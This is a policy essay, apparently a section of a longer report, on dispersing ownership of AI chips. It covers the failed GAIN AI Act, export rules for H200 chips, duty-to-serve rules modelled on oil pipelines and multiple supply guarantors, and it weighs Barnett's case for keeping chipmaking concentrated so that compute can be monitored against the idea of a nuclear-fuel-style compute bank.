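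The GAIN AI Act, sponsored by the US senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren, would have made chip companies offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before exporting them. It passed the Senate in October 2025, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026), but did not become law. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) confirms that negotiators removed the provision from the annual defence bill. Eastland reports that Nvidia led the lobbying against it, with White House support. A year later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that the best chips should go to American companies. Banks then told him that Nvidia had spent $5 million to defeat the act.

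The rules in force for H200 sales to China apply a weaker version of the idea by protecting the capacity available to American customers. Exporters must also certify that the United States has enough of the chips, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Banks's latest bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Lawmakers agreed to attach it to the same pending defence bill as the Chip Security Act.

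The act would have done little for small American buyers. Licensed sales to China made up about 2.2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the October quarter. If Nvidia had instead divided those chips among its other customers in proportion to their purchases, customers other than the hyperscalers would together have gained about 1% of its output. The act would have put an American university ahead of Alibaba but not ahead of Microsoft. The act's defeat shows that even a modest allocation rule with support in both parties can fail if the main supplier and the president oppose it.

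### Could suppliers have to serve everyone?

A broader rule would oblige chip companies to sell to any buyer on equal terms. American oil pipelines have had such a duty since 1906. When demand exceeds a pipeline's capacity, its operator must divide the space by published rules. Regulators have generally expected operators to keep about 10% of capacity for customers without long-term contracts.

Without that reserve, a duty to treat all buyers equally would let large buyers reduce small buyers' supply by inflating their own orders. Suppose a factory makes 100 chips, hyperscalers order 180 and dispersed owners order 20. If the factory fills half of every order, dispersed owners get 10. If the hyperscalers expect this and order 380, the factory can fill only a quarter of every order, and dispersed owners get 5. If a rule reserves 20 chips for dispersed owners, they get all 20, however many the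 hyperscalers order.

Regulators would have to define who qualified for the reserve. A neocloud that rents all its machines to Microsoft is legally a separate owner, and a large company could set up a hundred small subsidiaries. The rule might therefore have to cover who uses the chips as well as who owns them. Officials could check this only by collecting information that a hostile government could later misuse.

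Akimitsu doubts that competition law could impose such duties where they matter most. The most concentrated steps are abroad or under state control, and no merger review can create a second maker of EUV machines. He concludes that only export controls, industrial policy and new sources of supply can change those steps. His conclusion holds for the chain as a whole but is too pessimistic about parts of it. Nvidia and AMD are American companies, ASML is subject to EU law, and any country can set conditions for companies that sell there.

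Existing competition law would be a weak tool for securing supply. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the US Supreme Court confirmed that even a monopolist is usually free to choose its customers, so an American duty to serve would probably need a new statute. A foreign regulator, such as Brazil's, could order Nvidia to treat local co-operatives fairly, but Nvidia would still need an American licence to ship chips to them.

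### What if a government withdraws its guarantee?

A state that can order a company to supply dispersed owners can also order it to stop. The EU's priority orders lapse as soon as the crisis ends, and each crisis declaration lasts at most 12 months unless the Council renews it. American policy on the H20 chip changed twice within about three months. Owners who fear their own government have even less reason to rely on its promise of supply.

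Several guarantors would be safer than one. If one government guarantees an owner's whole supply and has a 10% chance of withdrawing each year, the owner has a 65% chance of losing everything within ten years. If three such governments each guarantee a third and decide independently, that chance falls to 28%, although the owner will almost certainly lose at least one of the three guarantees. Their decisions would not be fully independent while all their factories used American equipment. A Japanese guarantee of Rapidus wafers, for instance, might not survive an American ban.

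Dispersed owners could also enforce a supply guarantee themselves. If they held 20% of the world's compute, they could threaten to switch it off when a government stopped their deliveries. They would have to act together, and do so quickly because their share would halve in about nine months without new chips. The threat would be more credible if their contract or charter already specified what would happen after a missed delivery.

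### The case for keeping chipmaking concentrated

More producers and more owners would make it harder to stop dangerous AI. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments should keep the ability to restrain advanced AI in case they one day decide it threatens human survival. The regime he describes would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move all large clusters into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory.

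His argument for acting early depends on the difference between training a model and running it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but a few can run it afterwards. Governments could plausibly watch every cluster large enough for training, but they would have to watch very small clusters too if a catastrophically dangerous model already existed and someone had copied it. He also thinks the spread of chips may be practically irreversible, while new chips are much easier to track because so few factories make them.

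Barnett therefore calls concentrated chipmaking a "governance asset" and wants export controls to preserve it. At a minimum, he wants governments to let chipmaking equipment spread only to places that would probably accept future inspections. He also suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and offering them cloud access instead. Restricting equipment conflicts with building new foundries in some countries, and limiting chip purchases conflicts with dispersal itself.

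Dispersal on the scale considered here would create the problem he describes. At 2.6-fold growth, the world's stock would be about 52 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. If a thousand cities shared a fifth of it, each would have about 10,000, the bottom of Barnett's range for training a frontier model. Smaller holdings would make training harder, but a household with a few accelerators could still run a dangerous model that someone else had trained.

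Barnett's remedy has its own risks. Cloud access lasts only while the operator allows it, which is why people proposed dispersal. He lists the growing political influence of AI companies among the ways governments could lose the power to restrain AI, and letting only large cloud companies buy chips would strengthen some of the companies most likely to resist restraint. He says his recommendations would require giving up relatively little today, but someone who fears a monopoly on AI more than an uncontrollable model would disagree.

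Dispersed owners need a dependable share of chip output, but that output doesn't have to come from many factories. There is a small precedent in nuclear fuel. In 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency opened a bank of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, with room for 90 tonnes, roughly enough for one large reactor. A country that accepts international inspections can buy from the bank if political events interrupt its normal supply. This gives countries one less reason to build enrichment plants, which could also make material for weapons.

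A bank for AI compute would have to hold claims on future production, because chips stored for years would lose most of their value relative to newer ones. Inspectors at a small number of factories could count every accelerator that left and check that a fixed share went to dispersed owners. Barnett's regime would need the same count to make sure new chips reached only monitored sites.

The agreement would have to make delivery the default, so that nobody could stop a shipment unless every party consented. A country with a factory could still break the agreement by holding chips back, so the other parties would need a penalty they were willing to use, such as withholding memory or spare parts.

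Governments might accept such limits in exchange for wider participation. Barnett's regime would need the co-operation of countries that make no advanced chips, and a guaranteed share could reward them for accepting inspections. Dispersed owners would also keep their share if governments later halted chip production.

It is harder to decide where to keep the machines. Under Barnett's regime, a co-operative could own 10,000 accelerators but would have to keep them in a monitored data centre. It might share control of the power supply and post its own guards beside the inspectors. But a government could send soldiers to the building and seize every owner's machines at once. Seizing machines spread over a thousand towns would take far longer.
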